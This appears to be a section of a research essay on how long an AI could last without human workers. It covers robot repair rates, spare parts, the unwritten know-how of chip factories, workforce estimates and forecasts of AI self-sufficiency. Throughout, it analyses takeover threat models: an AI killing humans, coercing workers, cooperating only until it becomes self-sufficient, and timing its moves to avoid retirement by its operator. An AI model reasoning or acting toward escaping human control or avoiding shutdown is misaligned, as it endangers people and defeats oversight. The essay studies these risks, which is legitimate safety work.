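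Robots break down too. Meta's workers reported that time was lost to recharging and that people had to move some robots between buildings by hand. Beyondsoft, a technology services company, already sells field support for data-center robots.

Turyshev's station has 12 major robot units or sets of joints, and the model assumes that each has a 10% chance of failing in a year, which gives 1.2 failures a year in total. The repair work would keep a single robot busy for about a fifth of its available time, but the station needs at least three or four robots so that one breakdown doesn't stop all repairs. If four robots are each in working order 95% of the time and any two are enough, the station would be short of robots for about four hours a year. A software bug that disabled all four for one day would add 24 hours.

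An operator could store spare parts in advance. At Turyshev's failure rates, 200 spare cartridges would keep all 200 places filled for about eight years, and the robots would need only about ten major spare units in that time. The robots would add little to the size of the store but would make it much more varied, because they need motors, gears, cameras, batteries and grippers that the servers don't. Running out of any one of these could end repairs even if many good cartridges were left.

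With repair robots, an AI depends less on technicians but also depends on robot manufacturers, and it still depends on chip factories. The robot arm used by He and colleagues itself needed a computer with a high-end GPU to run its control program. The AI's operator would normally control the robots too, so the robots would make the AI easier to keep running but no harder to switch off.

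## Arguments and forecasts: how many people an AI needs, and for how long

How long an AI could last without people depends on mines, power plants and chip factories as well as data centers. Nobody can test all of these at once, so the evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with human economies and forecasters' judgments.

### Would an AI that killed everyone also kill itself?

In 2022, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts objects that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself.

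The grid would fail first, probably within days, and the hardware would wear out later. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years. Lightly used chips may last longer, since few of the old V100s described earlier failed. Making new GPUs would require a supply chain in which only a few companies, spread around the world, carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

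One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. Perhaps it could, but it would be risking its future on skills it hadn't tested. Even perfect robot hands might not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still can't do most skilled manual jobs. That risk is a good reason for a secure AI to wait, but a weaker one for an AI that expects its operator to delete it next month, because a 20% chance of survival is better than none.

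The AI could also practice making chips or running its own power grid first. AI Impacts replies that people would notice this much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. But companies may well give AI these jobs openly to save money, and then the practice would look like ordinary business.

The AI could also enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needs. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the relevant people are scattered across the world. That seems right for persuasion, but most of these people don't need to be persuaded. Copper miners, for example, already help keep data centers running without needing an opinion about them, and would keep working for wages.

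The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone, but concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

A reader's reply to the LessWrong copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, describes how a weaker system could doom itself by accident. The system plays the part of an evil AI, gains control of enough computers and power lines to cause a catastrophe, and later tries to call a repair crew that no longer exists. An AI's dependence on people can therefore deter it from killing them only if it understands that it needs them.

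A critical commenter on AI Impacts argues that the post overstates the difficulties because it never considers them from the AI's side. The commenter suggests asking what a person with the influence people might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could do to help an AI run without humans. The officer could buy solar panels, batteries, repair robots and ten years' worth of spare parts, and these purchases would look like sensible protection against shortages. They could extend an AI's life by years but would not give it a chip factory, so the comment weakens the claim that the AI would die soon much more than the claim that it would die eventually.

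### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a test for when AI no longer needs people. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry.

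Whether an AI could survive without people depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but people still do the work because they are cheaper or their union insists. If those people all died, the AI would have no robots at the plant and might lose power before it could build any. Cotra accepts a definition that depends on deployment because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

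Being able to survive does not mean being able to grow. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence calls a sector "adequate" once machines alone could produce anything in it. Farming is not yet adequate, because without farmers the tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

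An AI population could survive at the lowest of these levels if it shrank. Suppose it has 60,000 servers that each last six years, so it needs 10,000 new ones a year. If the loss of all humans cut production to 2,000 a year, the population would fall toward 12,000 servers (2,000 × 6) and could stay there. This assumes that the machines can also maintain the factories, which is the main difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making chips can take over a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Making fewer chips doesn't remove many of those steps.

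An AI economy could grow very fast and still depend on people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If one task in 20 still needed a human, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But the whole economy might stop if those workers all died suddenly.

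### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In the Asterisk interview the same year, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree about whether robots are limited by their bodies or their brains. Lee thinks no robot comes close to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't train robots on it. She also gave the usual reply that robots could use other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that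 are worse than eyes.

Cotra leans toward the view that robots are limited mainly by their control programs. Binder gives some support for this by pointing out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Many of those people also have a natural hand, so the example doesn't prove that hooks are enough, but it suggests that a clever controller can do a lot with a poor gripper. The best robot in the cable-cleaning test described earlier finished barely more than half its attempts, but the failures could have come from the gripper, the control program or both.

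Lee's stronger objection is about durability. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth buying for most jobs. He compares humanoid robots with Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects repairs and low profit margins are part of the reason.

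Lee and Cotra are closer on the speed of manufacturing than their forecasts suggest. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, roughly the current output she mentioned, annual doubling would bring the total built to 100 million after about 12 years and a billion after about 16, both within Lee's range. They disagree mainly about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that trend.

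If they are, manufacturers would have built about 20 million robots after ten years. A robot working around the clock could replace about four people working 40 hours a week, so 20 million might do the work of 80 million people. That would be enough for Cotra's forecast, but only if the robots were as skilled as people and rarely broke down.

Cotra also takes seriously a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI might direct people and machines in laboratories to create small, partly biological devices that reproduce themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks such technology could take decades. There is very little evidence on either side, since nobody has built such a device or an AI that could invent one.

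### What chip makers know but have not written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Dylan Patel, Steven Lee and Jeff Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, also say that restoring advanced chip production from zero would take decades. Neither estimate comes with a calculation.

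According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people acquire tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, by working alongside someone more experienced. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of whom work in Taiwan. It took four years to get operations running normally at a plant it opened in Washington State in the 1990s.

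AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) describes how TSMC brought hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training for its newer plant in Arizona. The head of TSMC Arizona said in October 2024 that the plant's early yield, the share of its chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues warn that this comparison overstates Arizona's performance. TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan, and Arizona began mostly with small chips, which are less likely to contain a defect than Nvidia's very large ones.

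Even so, Arizona suggests that newcomers can learn these skills in a year or two if experts teach them, but it is little evidence about a world in which all the experts are dead. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010) reports a similar debate about spaceships, in which most people doubted that documents alone could preserve technical skills.

Cotra replies that chip factories are a bottleneck for AI companies, so training AI on the knowledge that Lee describes would be profitable long before any catastrophe. Cotra adds that later AIs might be good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that people will try to automate the work, but suspects that factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people for the unexpected ones.

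Vincent Lee, Sai Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, make the stricter claim that if engineers never record what they know about chip design in a form AI can use, no improvement in AI models can recover that knowledge. This seems too strong, because people first gained the knowledge by experiment and an AI could do the same. But experiments take time and ruin a lot of silicon, and an AI with aging chips and no suppliers would be short of both. Its prospects would be far better if it had already worked in chip factories for years.

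### From tens of millions of people to thousands

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes a higher estimate for a whole technological civilization from the novelist Charles Stross, who put the minimum between 100 million and a billion people. Stross reasoned that even a specialty with 500 workers has to train about 20 new ones a year, and needs teachers and extra trainees to cover dropouts.

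In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, used US trade to estimate that about 600 million people would be enough. He counted 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who produce America's imports, and another 100 million who supply those producers. One commenter thought 500,000 to a million people could manage with the right automation.

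These figures include teachers, nurses and cooks for the whole population. An AI could do without most of what people consume, but it would still need whatever its own workers consume, so the figures are a loose upper limit on how many people it needs.

In the interview, Cotra asked whether a few thousand unskilled people, directed by the AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but thought it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

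The arithmetic favors Lee on thousands, but not on tens of millions. Suppose the AI needs 30 million workers today.

| Share of the work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of a typical job. If the chain employed 30 million people and output stayed the same, that would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million. Even if machines did more, the number could stay high because the sites are spread out and each might need people nearby. If there were 20,000 mines, plants and depots and each needed ten people on call, that would be 200,000 people, however little each of them did. The 30 million workers and the 20,000 sites are both invented round numbers.

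The number of people an AI needs matters because a smaller workforce is easier to control. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to rely on people it had coerced or volunteers who had taken its side, which it could hardly do if it needed 30 million.

### Rule without independence

No human ruler has ever been self-sufficient. Rulers rely on other people for food and weapons, and the earlier statistics on coups show how much they depend on soldiers and officials. An AI in power could likewise depend on people, as long as enough of them kept working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

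People could use an AI's reliance on them to bargain. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) suggests that humanity might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this leverage, though he warns that this could make conflict with AI worse. Workers could strike, but strikes work only if enough people join. A ruler, human or AI, can pay some workers and threaten others to keep working, and most people also need the power grid themselves.

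The LessWrong post *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI would gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them, because people are so much better at acting in the physical world. A commenter replied that an unfriendly AI would also cooperate, but would keep checking whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. The post gives good grounds to expect cooperation while the AI depends on people, but much less reason to expect it afterward.

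AI's dependence on human workers could end quickly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any human expert at remote work will probably arrive in the early 2030s. She expects it could use human labor to build robots and then, perhaps within a year or two, make its own chips and gather its own raw materials.

Automation would also make human rulers less dependent on their subjects. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need few taxpayers or soldiers, but would depend on the AI that ran the factories.

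### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Most of these estimates concern millions of AIs, but a discussion under Byrnes' LessWrong post *Foom & Doom 1* starts with only one. In this scenario, all humans die, but an AI as clever as John von Neumann runs on one solar-powered chip and can control two robots remotely. Each time the robots salvage another chip and more solar panels, the AI can start another copy. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts.

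One critic argued that the AI would lose power within weeks because the generators would fail. He dropped the objection when he learned that the AI in the example wasn't connected to the grid, and agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire, so an equally good AI with working robots should be able to do the same.

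One chip needs roughly 6 kilowatts of solar panels, an eighth of the amount calculated earlier for a whole server and about what an ordinary house has on its roof. Fitting a mind like von Neumann's onto one chip is a much bigger assumption, because today's largest models need at least eight chips.

A few decades is a reasonable guess for how long carefully stored AI hardware would last. Chips decay even in storage, through damp, corrosion and failing solder, and the buildings around them would eventually leak. Even the Voyager probes, which were built to last, have run for only about half a century. Decay would stop the AI long before it used up its spare chips. If each chip lasted six years in use and the spares never decayed, an abandoned site with 10,000 chips could keep one running for 60,000 years.

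The robots are the weaker point. Suppose each breaks down once a month on average and a working robot needs a day to repair a broken one. With two robots, the calculation used earlier for two copies gives about 17 months before both are broken at once, with none left to make repairs. Three robots, repairing one at a time, would last about 15 years, and four would last more than a century. But if each robot breaks down once a week, as in Lee's example, two would last about five weeks and four about seven months. The AI would have to build more robots almost immediately, or start with better ones.

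If the AI got through that period, the number of robots could grow quickly. Two robots, doubling in number every two years, would become about 2 million in 40 years if they could find or make the parts. They would then have to produce new chips before the last stored ones failed. Patel and colleagues estimate that restoring advanced chip production would take decades, but they assume that the rest of human industry is still there to help. The AI could use older, simpler chips, though these would run it more slowly or not at all.

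An AI with this much ability and a few durable robots could therefore plausibly survive for several years. Whether it could rebuild an industry before its stored chips failed is very uncertain, because the chips would probably last for decades and making new ones would probably take decades too. No current system has robots good enough to attempt this.

### Forecasts without a map

None of these forecasts starts from a count of the jobs that machines would have to take over. Cotra said in the interview that she craved a detailed map of AI production, showing how many people, machines and power plants it needs and how many of those people could die without affecting the AIs. Nobody has made one, and it would be hard to do because even the suppliers of ordinary components for AI servers are difficult to trace, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

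Yamakawa took a more systematic approach, listing 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need, such as self-repair and resource acquisition. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current technology levels. But he drew up the list with ChatGPT's help and had chatbots rate how hard each technology would be. The list is more useful than the time estimate, since the ratings reflect what people had written by 2024.

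Cotra's and Lee's numbers are also judgments, though both say what would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became cheap, numerous and easy to repair. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work at places like TSMC.

The difference between ten years and fifty matters a great deal to policymakers, but less to an AI whose weights are in safe storage. If the chance of losing every copy is 1% a year, the weights have a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 61% chance of lasting fifty. At 0.1% a year, the chances are 99% and 95%.

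Waiting is riskier for an AI that wants to hold power itself, because its operator would normally retire it long before even Cotra's date, and someone would then have to choose to restart it.
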